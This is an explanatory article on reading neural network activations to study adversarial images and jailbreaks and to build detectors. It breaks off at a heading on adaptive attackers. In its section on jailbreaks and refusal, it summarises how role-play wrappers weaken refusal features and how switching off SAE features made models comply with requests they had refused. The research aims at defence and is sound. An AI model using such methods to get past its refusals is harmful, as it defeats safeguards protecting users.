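# Exposing neural network activations through APIs to study adversarial inputs and build defences

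## What are activations, and what does an ordinary model API leave out?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Most people who use the largest networks do so through an API (application programming interface), a service that accepts a request over the internet and runs the network on its owner's computers. An ordinary API sends back the output, usually text, but not the activations.

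Security researchers want to see activations because some people design inputs to make networks misbehave. For example, a change to a photograph too small to notice can make an image classifier mislabel it, and a forbidden request placed inside a story can get a chatbot to comply. Any such input affects the output through the activations, so it may alter them in a way that a defender could learn to recognise. Researchers first pursued this idea with image classifiers and now also pursue it with language models. The companies that own the models could let outside researchers see activations through the API, but activations can reveal what a user typed and may help someone copy or attack the model.

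### From input to output

Engineers build a network in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. If h_0 is the input and h_l is the list that comes out of layer l, then

h_l = f_l(h_(l-1))

where f_l is whatever calculation layer l performs. Typically the layer multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and replaces any negative total with zero. Training sets the weights, and after that they stay the same for every input. The activations are different for every input.

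Take a camera with only two pixels, and a network that has to decide whether it is looking at an edge (one pixel brighter than the other) or at something flat. The first layer computes two hidden values:

a = max(0, left − right)

b = max(0, right − left)

The second layer turns these into one score for each possible answer:

edge = a + b

flat = 1

Suppose the left pixel has brightness 3 and the right pixel has brightness 1. Then a = 2 and b = 0, the score for "edge" is 2, the score for "flat" is 1, and the network outputs "edge". These raw scores are called logits. To get probabilities, the network raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives about 73% for "edge" and 27% for "flat".

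Swapping the pixels makes the input (1, 3), which gives a = 0 and b = 2. The scores are still 2 for "edge" and 1 for "flat", so the label, probabilities and logits are exactly the same as in the first case, but the hidden values have changed from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The basic reason to look at the hidden values is that somebody who sees only the output cannot tell the two cases apart, no matter how many decimal places the API returns.

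The provider can already see that the two inputs differ, and in a network of any size, once the weights are fixed, the hidden values contain no information that the input lacked. They can still be useful because the network has already processed the input. That processing adds little when the question is which of two pixels is brighter, since anyone can read that off the input. It is much harder to tell from a page of English whether the writer is using a short story to extract instructions for a weapon, and a large model may already have done much of the processing needed to tell in order to produce its reply.

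A gradient measures how much one number would change if another changed slightly. During training, gradients show how to adjust each weight. An attacker cares more about gradients with respect to the input. For the input (3, 1), the "edge" logit rises by 1 for every unit of brightness added on the left and falls by 1 for every unit added on the right. An attacker who wants the answer "flat" would therefore dim the left pixel and brighten the right one. At (2.4, 1.6), the first hidden value and the "edge" logit are both 0.8. "Flat" wins with its score of 1, although the left pixel is still clearly brighter.

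### Tokens, hidden states and jailbreaks

Language models work the same way, but with text instead of pixels. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model might split "computation" into "com", "put" and "ation" (Bucknall and Trager, 2023, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*). The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer updates every token's list, mixing in information from the tokens before it. A token's list after a given layer is called a hidden state.

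After the last layer, the model uses the final token's hidden state to compute one logit for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling algorithm then uses these logits to pick the next token. When its temperature setting is 0, it always picks the token with the highest logit, and at higher temperatures it picks tokens with lower logits more often. The chosen token is added to the text, and the process repeats. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers in each hidden state would produce a million of these numbers per token, but the customer would receive only the token's text, which may be only part of a word.

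The doctored pixels at (2.4, 1.6) are a small example of an adversarial input, an input built to make a model misbehave. Real ones come in two main kinds. The first is an altered image, with small pixel changes that lead a classifier to the wrong label. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker with access to gradients can use them more or less directly to choose the changes. The second is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a language model to do what it was trained to refuse. Words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, so attackers try role-play, odd phrasings and foreign languages, or run a program that searches for strings of tokens that work.

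Researchers in this field often use two tools to read activations. The simpler one is the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect some property of the input or output. For example, a researcher might collect activations from a thousand jailbreaks and a thousand harmless prompts, then fit a formula that separates the two groups. In the two-pixel network, the formula a − b is already a probe for which side is brighter. It gives +2 for the first input and −2 for the second. A formula that used only the logits could not tell these inputs apart, because their logits are identical.

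A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features. It is trained to rebuild the original activations accurately while keeping as few features active at once as it can. People then look at which inputs activate each feature, and they can label many of the features, for example as "text about chemistry". Unlike a probe, which requires someone to decide in advance what to look for, an SAE learns its features before anyone labels them.

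### What an API call returns

An API could return anything from only the answer to the model's full internals. Here is what each kind of access would give for the two-pixel network.

| What the caller receives | Input (3, 1) | Input (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Label | edge | edge |
| Probabilities (edge, flat) | 73%, 27% | 73%, 27% |
| Logits (edge, flat) | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Activations (a, b) | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
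| Gradient of the "edge" logit with respect to the input | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Commercial APIs that report probabilities usually give their natural logarithms, called log-probabilities or "logprobs". In the toy network these are −0.31 for "edge" and −1.31 for "flat". The gap between them is 1, the same as the gap between the logits, so a complete set of logprobs differs from the logits only by a constant shift. In practice, an API that offers logprobs reports them only for the chosen token and a handful of alternatives.

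OpenAI's API returns text by default and lets the caller ask for extras. *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main text interface, lists eight extras, which include neither activations nor gradients. Most relate to tools and files, such as search results or the output of code that the model ran. One is the logprobs of the reply, and another is an encrypted copy of the reasoning tokens the model generates before it replies. The customer's software can send this copy back on the next turn of a conversation.

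Even logprobs have become harder to get. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, does not support them, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requires callers to leave logprobs out of a request unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so customers can presumably still get logprobs from those three by turning reasoning off.

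Support for logprobs varied among the earlier GPT-5 models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives for each token. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when users requested two or more, although GPT-5.4 later accepted such requests. Some other models in the series rejected all requests for logprobs, with an error message that logprobs "are not supported with reasoning models".

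Google seems to have done the same, though the evidence is thinner. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* announced logprobs for Gemini models on Vertex AI, the company's cloud platform, and declared that "the model's reasoning is no longer a black box". That was an overstatement, because logprobs describe only the end of the computation, and different computations can produce the same output, as the two-pixel network shows. A developer later reported on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that the two models in the title returned no logprobs, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Another post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that Google's newer programming interface omits the settings for requesting them. Both posts are individual users' reports, which are weaker evidence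 than documentation would be.

According to NDIF's *Get Started*, ordinary commercial APIs do not let customers access model internals, which include activations. NDIF has a stake in this claim because it runs a free service that gives researchers this access to open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). But OpenAI's reference page confirms the claim for OpenAI.

The lack of activations limits what people study through APIs. Bucknall and Trager checked how the researchers in 66 AI safety papers, published between 2020 and April 2023, had accessed their models. Five of the 15 papers that evaluated models' capabilities or safety worked only through an API, but none of the 25 that tried to explain how models work inside did. Fourteen of those 25 used models built by the researchers' own organisations, nine used open-source models and two used a mixture. The sample leans towards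 the big laboratories because the search started from their publications, but a different sample would probably not have included many studies of activations through services that don't return them.

### Black, grey and white boxes

People who write about model access distinguish three levels. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as logits or some activations. White-box access means full access to activations, gradients and weights.

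The line between grey-box and white-box access differs between papers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts the ability to observe activations inside the model as grey-box access, along with access to logits and logprobs and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further) on one's own data. It defines white-box access as full access to activations and gradients, including the ability to change them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives logits, samples of internal logs and the model's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning) as examples of grey-box access. It defines white-box access as full visibility into the weights, the architecture, the training data and "all internal components". That definition does not name activations, but the paper's definition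 of black-box access names them as an internal component, so full access to activations should count as white-box.

Both papers came out in January 2026 and share two authors, Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood, but they disagree about chain of thought and weights. Charnock and colleagues place chain of thought under black-box access. Brundage and colleagues count access as white-box only if the evaluator can see the weights. Charnock and colleagues leave weights off their list of white-box methods and suggest that a developer could offer white-box access through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers. A company that promises "grey-box access" therefore may or may not provide activations. By the looser standard, a customer who gets logprobs from an ordinary commercial API already has grey-box access.

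Read access lets a researcher see activations, while write access lets them change activations as the model runs. With write access to the two-pixel network, a researcher could feed in (3, 1), set the first hidden value to zero and see the answer change from "edge" to "flat". This would establish that the first hidden value was responsible for the answer, which read access alone could only suggest.

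Bucknall and Trager call the two permissions inspecting and modifying, and point out that neither requires the other. A researcher can zero out part of a model and learn from the result without knowing what numbers were there before. A researcher can also train a probe on activations without seeing them, because the provider can run the training on its own machines.

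## What does an adversarial input do inside a network?

An adversarial image is almost identical to an ordinary one, but the network labels it differently, so the activations for the two images must diverge somewhere inside the network. Anyone who can read the activations can look for where this happens.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained with simple arithmetic how a change too small to notice can have a large effect. Take a single hidden value that is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most e. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. All the changes then push the total in the same direction, and it rises by

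e × (|w_1| + |w_2| + ... + |w_n|) = e × m × n

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. With 1,000 inputs, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and e = 0.01, the shift is 1.0. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is very hard to see. A shift of 1.0 in a hidden value may be enough to change the label.

Random changes of the same size shift the total much less, because they mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.1 and each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the total typically shifts by about 0.03. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs, n, because the deliberate shift is proportional to n and the random one to the square root of n.

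To attack a whole network, Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient in place of the weights and moved every pixel by e in whichever direction increased the network's error. On handwritten digits, with a fairly large e of 0.25, one network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images. Training that kind of network on random noise barely helped, but training a larger version on adversarial images cut the figure to 17.9%. The same attack raised the error rate of a classifier with no hidden layers, which had to tell 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%. So adversarial images can fool even a simple classifier, although a deep network gives the change more chances to grow.

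### How the change grows with depth

To follow a change through a network, researchers run the original image x and the altered image x' and compare the activations at each layer:

||h_l(x') − h_l(x)|| / ||h_l(x)||

Here h_l is the list of activations after layer l, and the double bars denote the size of a list, for example the sum of its absolute values. A result of 0.1 means the activations at that layer changed by 10%.

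In the two-pixel network, the attack moved the input from (3, 1) to (2.4, 1.6). The pixel values changed by a total of 1.2, which is 30% of their original sum of 4. The hidden values went from (2, 0) to (0.8, 0), a change of 60%, so the first layer doubled the relative change. Brightening both pixels by 0.6 would also change the input by 30%, but the hidden values would stay at (2, 0) because the layer responds only to the difference between the pixels.

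Large networks behave similarly. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, applied this measure to the image classifier Inception v3. For adversarial images, the gap grew from layer to layer, and at the top it was far larger than for images with random noise. The curves average only 30 images, but a second experiment supports them. Liao and colleagues trained a program to remove the attacker's changes from the pixels. On the harder of their two tests with attacks aimed at Inception v3, the program removed more than half of the pixel change, but the classifier's accuracy still fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining change had grown again as it passed through the layers.

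They then trained the program to restore the network's original final scores rather than the original pixels. Accuracy on the same test rose to 69.2%, although the cleaned images differed more from the originals in their pixels than the attacked images did. The pixel distance between two images is therefore a poor guide to the distance between their activations at the top of the network.

*Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) makes the comparison with noise fairer by scaling the noise to the same size as the attack. The adversarial change still grew faster. In the third stage of the network, the random change shrank, while the adversarial change jumped towards the end. Every layer stretches some directions and shrinks others, and the jump came where the adversarial change, unlike the random noise, lined up closely with the direction that the layer stretched most. An attack on a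 deep network therefore seems to work much as it does in the single sum above, by changing values in the directions the weights respond to most.

The growth is also uneven across layers. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) divided the squared change after each layer by the squared change before it, adjusting for the number of activations. They did this for attacked images and for images with harmless alterations such as crops, flips and added noise, across 12 combinations of dataset and network. The ratios went beyond the normal range for harmless alterations at one or more layers in 87.5% of the attacked images and 3.6% of the harmlessly altered ones. On average, an attacked image's largest ratio made up 70% of the sum of its ratios. But some images from two of the stronger attacks stayed within the harmless range at every layer, and Yun and colleagues say the pattern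 depends on the setting.

All of these measurements need the original image for comparison. A researcher who made the altered image has the original, but a deployed detector usually receives only one image, which makes detection harder.

### Tracing the route

The size of the gap at each layer doesn't show which neurons (individual hidden values or small groups of them) produced it. *Bluff*, by Das, Park and colleagues (2020), is an interactive map of the neurons that an attack affects in an earlier Inception network. For each neuron, the tool finds the highest activation in each image and takes the median over many images. The attack has excited the neuron if this median is higher for attacked images than for ordinary ones, and inhibited it if the median is lower. Users work out what a neuron responds to by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

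One attack made the network label giant pandas as armadillos. It excited a neuron that responds to brown birds, which are small and round like armadillos, and then neurons for scales, bumps and mesh in later layers. Another made the network label diamondback rattlesnakes as vine snakes, partly by exciting neurons that respond to blue, although vine snakes are green. Das and colleagues also found that, compared with a strong version of the snake attack, a weak version relied more on neurons that ordinary images of either snake do not usually activate, so a defender who studied only strong attacks could miss those neurons.

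Another approach traces the effective path, the part of the network that contributes most to the winning score. The analyst starts at the winning output and keeps the smallest set of neurons that together supply, say, half of its value. The analyst then does the same for each of those neurons, layer by layer, back to the input. In the two-pixel network, the path for the input (3, 1) runs through the first hidden value, and the path for (1, 3) runs through the second. If an altered panda reaches the label "armadillo" by a path that real armadillos rarely use, the mismatch suggests that someone has tampered with the image.

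A map of paths can be hard to use in a network with many layers. Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich (2021), in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles*, criticise an earlier tool of this kind for giving little guidance about which layers to examine. Their activation profiles reduce each layer's activations to one number per image, chosen so that images with similar activations get similar numbers. Each image then becomes a line running across the layers. The line for an altered image starts close to the line for the original and diverges at some layer, and the analyst can see which class it joins. One number per layer leaves out detail, so analysts mainly use the profile to choose a layer, then inspect its neurons one at a time.

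These methods use only read access, so they can't show that the neurons for blue influenced the vine snake label. Activation patching, which also needs write access, can test this. The analyst saves the activations from a run on the original image, then copies some of them into a run on the altered image. If this restores the correct label, the activations that were replaced contributed to the error.

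In the two-pixel network, copying the first hidden value from the clean run into the attacked run changes the hidden values from (0.8, 0) to (2, 0), and the label goes back from "flat" to "edge". Copying the second changes nothing, because it was 0 in both runs. The attack therefore changed the label through the first hidden value.

In a network where each layer feeds only the next, copying an entire layer's activations from the clean run always restores the clean output, because the later layers receive no other input. This does not show where the error arose, so analysts copy smaller pieces, such as one neuron or one region of the image. In many modern networks, each layer adds to a running total, so analysts can copy a single layer's contribution. The layer whose clean contribution does most to restore the right answer is the best candidate for the source of the error. Patching can mislead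 when several parts of the network carry the same error, because repairing only one of them then has little effect on the output.

### Why do adversarial images exist?

The arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues assumes that the network behaves like one big weighted sum near an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests this assumption. A network whose units replace negative totals with zero is exactly linear until some unit switches on or off. The tested networks did not stay linear along the line from an image to its adversarial version, and their units switched more often in that direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that the assumption is false, which seems right if the assumption is exact linearity. But a network's output can change slope many times and still rise steadily, so the result doesn't rule out the looser idea that the effects of many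 small changes to the image add up.

Even the looser idea does not explain why networks learn weights that an attacker can exploit so easily. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced the problem to the training data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Some features are useful but not robust. For example, a faint texture might be common in photographs of cats, and an attacker could add it to a photograph of a dog without anyone noticing. Training rewards a network for accuracy, so the network learns to use fragile features as well as robust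 ones.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered every image in a training set until a network gave it a different label, then recorded that label as the correct one. A picture that was plainly of a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images did well on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. Since the visible content of the training images didn't help predict their labels, the new network must have learned from the alterations, and what it learned also worked on real cats. This would also explain why an attack on one network often works on another, since both will have learned similar fragile features from similar data.

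Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports fragile but predictive features in five sets of medical images. It is less certain how general these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether they are as useful as natural image features. *Natural Jammers* (2026), which studies whether fragile features can mislead a classifier on unaltered photographs, summarises the 2023 paper's objection as the claim that these features help only when a network learns from labels.

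Crawford and colleagues also found adversarial images that the theory does not cover. They trained four extra copies of a network, differing only in their random starting weights, and checked whether an attack on the original also changed the copies' outputs. If it did, the attack had probably changed something in the image that all the networks had learned to use. If the copies' outputs hardly changed, the attack had exploited a quirk of the original's weights, which the researchers call an adversarial bug. Very small attacks on ordinary networks often relied on bugs, and larger ones mostly relied on fragile features.

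The two kinds also respond differently to small edits. Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured attacked images slightly. Images from a standard attack kept the attacker's label 95% of the time, while images designed not to fool the copies went back to the correct label 86% of the time. The paper treats bugs and fragile features as two ends of a spectrum, and the test depends on the copies having learned roughly the same things. Still, these results are good evidence that adversarial images do not all have the same cause.

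Another result in the same paper counts against part of the original theory. Ilyas and colleagues had also built a training set meant to contain only robust features, by making images that matched the originals in the last hidden layer of an attack-resistant network. They reported that ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust network. Crawford and colleagues tested this method against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. The resulting network classified 2.0% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on adversarial images. They attribute this to fragile features that had survived in the supposedly robust set.

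A different explanation concerns how networks store features. Many researchers think that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activations. A layer with 500 numbers has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. To represent more features than that, a network has to use directions that overlap, which is called superposition. Reading one feature then picks up a little of the others:

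reading of feature j = a_j + the sum of a_i × (v_j · v_i) over all other features i

Here a_i is how strongly feature i is present, v_i is its direction, and v_j · v_i is the overlap between two directions, which is 0 when they are at right angles. An ordinary image activates few features at once, so the interference stays small. But suppose 100 features each overlap with "armadillo" by 0.1. An attacker who raises all of them by 0.1 raises the reading for "armadillo" by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0 without adding anything that looks like an armadillo. This is the same sum as in the linear account, but over features inside the network.

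The idea comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which reports that very small networks became more vulnerable as they packed more features into each dimension, but is cautious about whether the same holds for real networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) reports that in toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 hidden values, more superposition generally brought more vulnerability, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition.

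Gorton and Lewis used SAEs to gather indirect evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier. The SAEs reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. At the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated about 126 SAE features each, compared with about 351 (2.8 times as many) for images from an attack that takes many small steps and about 128 for images from a one-step attack. Gorton and Lewis say they had no way to change the amount of superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed too.

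Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) have the most direct evidence, in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They built small networks that sorted inputs into classes through a narrow middle layer, so that they could calculate the best possible attack from the directions of the features. Attacks found by following gradients pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical direction. When they made the middle layer wide enough to give each class its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The share of attacks on one network that also worked on another rose from 5%, when the data allowed networks to arrange their features differently, to 98%, when the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

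The evidence is weaker for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues found that an attack that makes a truck look like a car also changes the scores for unrelated classes, lowering "horse" and raising "ship", and that overlaps between the class directions predict this pattern. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the network represented ten classes with two numbers, but only 0.16 when it used ten numbers. The network with two numbers labelled just 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, against 89.3% for the wider one, so the prediction was more accurate in the network that classified worse. They got correlations of up to 0.79 without a narrow layer by penalising large weights heavily during training. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it.

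These explanations are less opposed than the papers' titles suggest, because a network could learn fragile features from its data, store them in overlapping directions and add up an attacker's small pushes, all at once. But how much each contributes matters for recognising attacks from activations. If an attack adds the same fragile features that real armadillos have, the activations should look much like a real armadillo's. An attack on overlapping features should instead activate combinations that ordinary images never produce, as Stevinson and colleagues expect. The 351 active features that Gorton and Lewis counted fit the second case, but their one-step attack left no such obvious sign.

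### Jailbreaks and refusal

Jailbreaks change words instead of pixels, with no limit like e on the size of the change. Researchers usually want to know whether the model refuses, so they look for a signal of refusal in the hidden states and study what affects it.

One way to find such a signal is to average the hidden states for prompts a model refuses and subtract the average for similar but harmless prompts. The difference is a direction, and the more closely a new hidden state points along it, the stronger the refusal signal. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, did this for two small open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Harmful prompts had a clearly stronger signal than harmless ones, and the signal grew from layer to layer up to the layer where they measured the direction. Some of that growth is expected, because hidden states from nearby layers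 tend to resemble each other.

Prakash and colleagues then used SAEs to test what causes refusal. When they switched off certain sets of features, the models complied with many requests they had refused before, so those features must contribute to refusal. Some of the features were inactive on these prompts until the researchers switched off others, and then took over their role. A tool that displayed only the features active during a normal run would not have shown these backups. The features' labels were not much help either, because some related to harm or violence but most related to programming or punctuation.

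The model refused the harmful prompts used to find this direction and answered the harmless ones, so the direction may represent harmfulness, refusal or both. A jailbreak could in principle work by making a request look harmless to the model, which would weaken both signals. Or the model could still represent the request as harmful but fail to refuse it, in which case a probe for harmfulness could catch a jailbreak that a probe for refusal would miss. To separate the two signals, researchers need prompts where only one is present, such as harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

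*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026) measured how a jailbreak changes a model's hidden states for the request inside it. Many jailbreaks leave the original request intact and surround it with other text, such as a role-play story. The request's words therefore appear in both the bare prompt and the jailbreak, and any difference in their hidden states must come from the surrounding text. Comparing the whole prompts would mix this effect with differences that arise only because a story contains different words from a bare request.

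Their method, CC-Delta, runs both versions through the model and uses an SAE to turn the hidden state of each token in the request into features. For each pair of prompts it then computes

d = (average features of the request alone) − (average features of the same tokens inside the wrapper)

Suppose a feature for dangerous requests averages 0.8 over the tokens of a plain request and 0.3 over the same tokens inside a story. Its entry in d is 0.5, which means the story weakened the feature's activation.

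Any change of context will shift some features, so a single pair is weak evidence. Assogba and colleagues used 2,020 pairs and looked for features that shifted consistently in one direction. Even their smallest SAE had about 65,000 features, so more than 3,000 would pass a test at the usual 5% threshold by chance, and they applied a standard correction for this. They ranked the remaining features by the size of the typical shift relative to how much it varied. They also removed any feature that shifted in more than 95% of the pairs, reasoning that it probably reflected the general style of the wrappers. However, this rule would also remove a feature that nearly every jailbreak really does suppress.

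The comparison works only when the request appears word for word inside the jailbreak, so it cannot handle attacks that rephrase the request. It also misses the effect of anything a wrapper adds after the request, because a token's hidden state does not depend on later tokens.

A consistent shift does not prove a cause, since a role-play story would presumably also change some features of a harmless request. The defence that Assogba and colleagues built on the method provides better evidence. It pushes the selected features back towards their values in the plain request while the model runs, and it made all four models they tested harder to jailbreak.

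## Can activations show that an image has been tampered with?

Activations often reveal that an image has been altered if the attacker did not expect anyone to check them, but an attacker who expects the check can usually avoid detection. Researchers had good evidence for both points by 2021, and most tests from 2025 and 2026 support them.

When an attack makes a network label an image of a panda as an armadillo, the image's activations may still differ considerably from those of real armadillo images. A detector can use this difference to flag the image without having the original photograph. The network's owner runs the training images through the network, records the normal activations for each class, and compares each new image's activations with that record. Three detectors from 2017 to 2019 do this in different ways, and researchers still build on them or measure new detectors against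 them.

### Nearest neighbours

Carrara, Falchi and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting adversarial example attacks to deep neural networks*, proposed looking up the training images that a new image most resembles. First the network labels the image. The detector then takes the image's activations at one hidden layer and finds the 1,000 training images with the closest activations. Its score is the share of these neighbours that have the label the network chose, with closer neighbours counting for more:

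score = (total weight of neighbours with the chosen label) / (total weight of all neighbours)

In one version, a neighbour's weight is 1 divided by its squared distance from the new image. If the score falls below a threshold, the detector rejects the label.

The group tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and gave fuller results in *Adversarial image detection in deep neural networks* (2018). When an attack made the network label a revolver as a mousetrap, the score rounded to 0.00 because hardly any of the image's neighbours were mousetraps. The detector did worse when the true and false classes looked alike. A jeep mislabelled as a pickup truck scored 0.11, which is high for this method because genuine images can also have few neighbours of their own class.

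The first experiment used a network called OverFeat and 1,992 altered images from two attacks. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the detector missed about 15% of the altered images and rejected about 15% of the genuine ones. At those rates, if 1 in every 1,000 images sent to a service were an attack, fewer than 1 in 170 alarms would be real. A lower threshold rejected less than 2% of genuine images, but it caught only a little over half of the images from one attack and a little over 40% from the other.

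The detector worked best at layers between the earliest and the last. Carrara and colleagues tried 12 layers of Inception v3, and accuracy was 60% at the earliest, 79% at the eighth and 62% at the last. For the stronger of the two attacks, it fell from 85% at the eighth layer to 53% at the last, which is barely better than guessing. The detector compares the image with the class the network now assigns it, and by the last layer a strong attack has made the two look alike, even though Liao and colleagues found that the gap between an altered image and its original is largest at the top of the network. The earliest layers are less useful because they don't yet separate the classes well.

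### Distance from the class average

A nearest-neighbour detector has to store activations for the whole training set and search them for every new image. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) replaces the search with a short summary of the activations at a layer. The summary contains the average activations for each class and one estimate, shared by all classes, of how much activations normally vary around their class average.

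The detector measures how far a new image lies from the closest class average, relative to this normal variation. This is called the Mahalanobis distance. When the hidden values vary independently of one another, its square is

d² = the sum of (h_j − m_j)² / v_j over all hidden values j

where h_j is a hidden value for the new image, m_j is its average for the class and v_j is its variance, a measure of how widely it spreads. When hidden values tend to rise and fall together, the full formula corrects for that too.

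Suppose a layer has two hidden values, which average (4, 0) for armadillos and have variances of 1 and 0.25. The network labels two new images "armadillo". Their hidden values are (3, 0.5) and (3, 1.5), and their squared distances are

(3 − 4)² / 1 + (0.5 − 0)² / 0.25 = 1 + 1 = 2

(3 − 4)² / 1 + (1.5 − 0)² / 0.25 = 1 + 9 = 10

If the hidden values follow a bell curve, 95% of real armadillo images have a squared distance below 5.99. A detector with that threshold accepts the first image and flags the second. It would also flag 1 in 20 real armadillo images.

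Dividing by the variance changes which images the detector flags. An image at (2, 0.5) is farther from the average in a straight line than the flagged image (2.06 against 1.80), but the detector accepts it because its squared Mahalanobis distance is only 5. Images of real armadillos vary widely in the first hidden value and very little in the second, so an unusual second value is better evidence of tampering.

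The full detector measures this distance at several layers and adds the results, using weights for each layer that it learns from examples of clean and attacked images. Before each measurement, it also nudges the image slightly towards the closest class, because Lee and colleagues found that this can separate normal and abnormal images more clearly. The nudge requires gradients, so a researcher who can read activations but not gradients could run only a simpler version without it.

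Lee and colleagues tested two networks on three collections of small images, with four attacks. These were the results for one network, a ResNet, on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of ten kinds of object such as trucks and aeroplanes:

| Attack | AUROC, tuned on the same attack | AUROC, tuned only on FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack) | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| BIM (many small steps) | 0.996 | 0.989 |
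| DeepFool (seeks the smallest change that works) | 0.916 | 0.781 |
| CW (Carlini and Wagner's attack) | 0.958 | 0.939 |

The right-hand column is closer to real use, where a defender can't know which attack will come next. The detector still did well on two of the three attacks it had not seen, but much worse on DeepFool. On photographs of house numbers, the AUROC for an unseen DeepFool attack was only 0.722.

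Tampering seems to be harder to detect in larger images. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks Through Neural Activations* (Annett, Andersen and colleagues, 2021) tested a related method on ImageNet photographs. The method checked at each layer whether an image's activations were closest to the average for its predicted class, and gave later layers more weight. The AUROC was 0.74 for a CW attack and 0.66 for FGSM. Each layer's activations had been compressed to two numbers, which probably discarded useful detail, so this is weak evidence against distance methods in general.

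### Agreement between layers

An altered image can have fairly normal activations at each layer but still shift between classes from one layer to the next in a way that ordinary images don't. *NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that checks for both unusual activations and unusual shifts.

Ma and colleagues first check the values at each layer. They train a separate model for every layer, using ordinary images, to estimate how normal a new set of activations is. For the second check, they attach a small classifier to each layer, train it to predict the label from that layer alone, and record which predictions tend to follow one another in ordinary images. In their example, the prediction at an early layer might be "bat" because the layer responds to wings, and the prediction at the next layer might correct this to "bird". But if the prediction changes from "dog" to "bird"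 between layers, something is probably wrong. A final model combines the results of all the checks into one verdict.

Ma and colleagues tested NIC on 13 networks with 11 attacks. Some attacks made tiny changes to pixels, while others darkened the image, added a visible patch or imitated dirt on a camera lens. NIC caught about 90% or more of the altered images in nearly every test, and often caught all of them. It wrongly flagged at most about 4% of unaltered images in the datasets of digits, faces and small photographs, but 7% to 16% in ImageNet.

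The two checks are better at catching different attacks. On CIFAR-10, the check on values alone caught every FGSM image, while the check on neighbouring layers alone caught 52%. For an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, the figures were 63% and 98% respectively. FGSM shifts many activations a little from the first layer onwards, which makes the values look abnormal. Changing a few pixels disturbs fewer activations in the early layers but can activate the wrong neurons in later ones.

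NIC also has a practical advantage over Lee and colleagues' detector because it learns only from ordinary images, without examples of attacks. It added less than 10% to the running time of small networks and less than 30% to that of ImageNet networks.

### When the attacker knows about the detector

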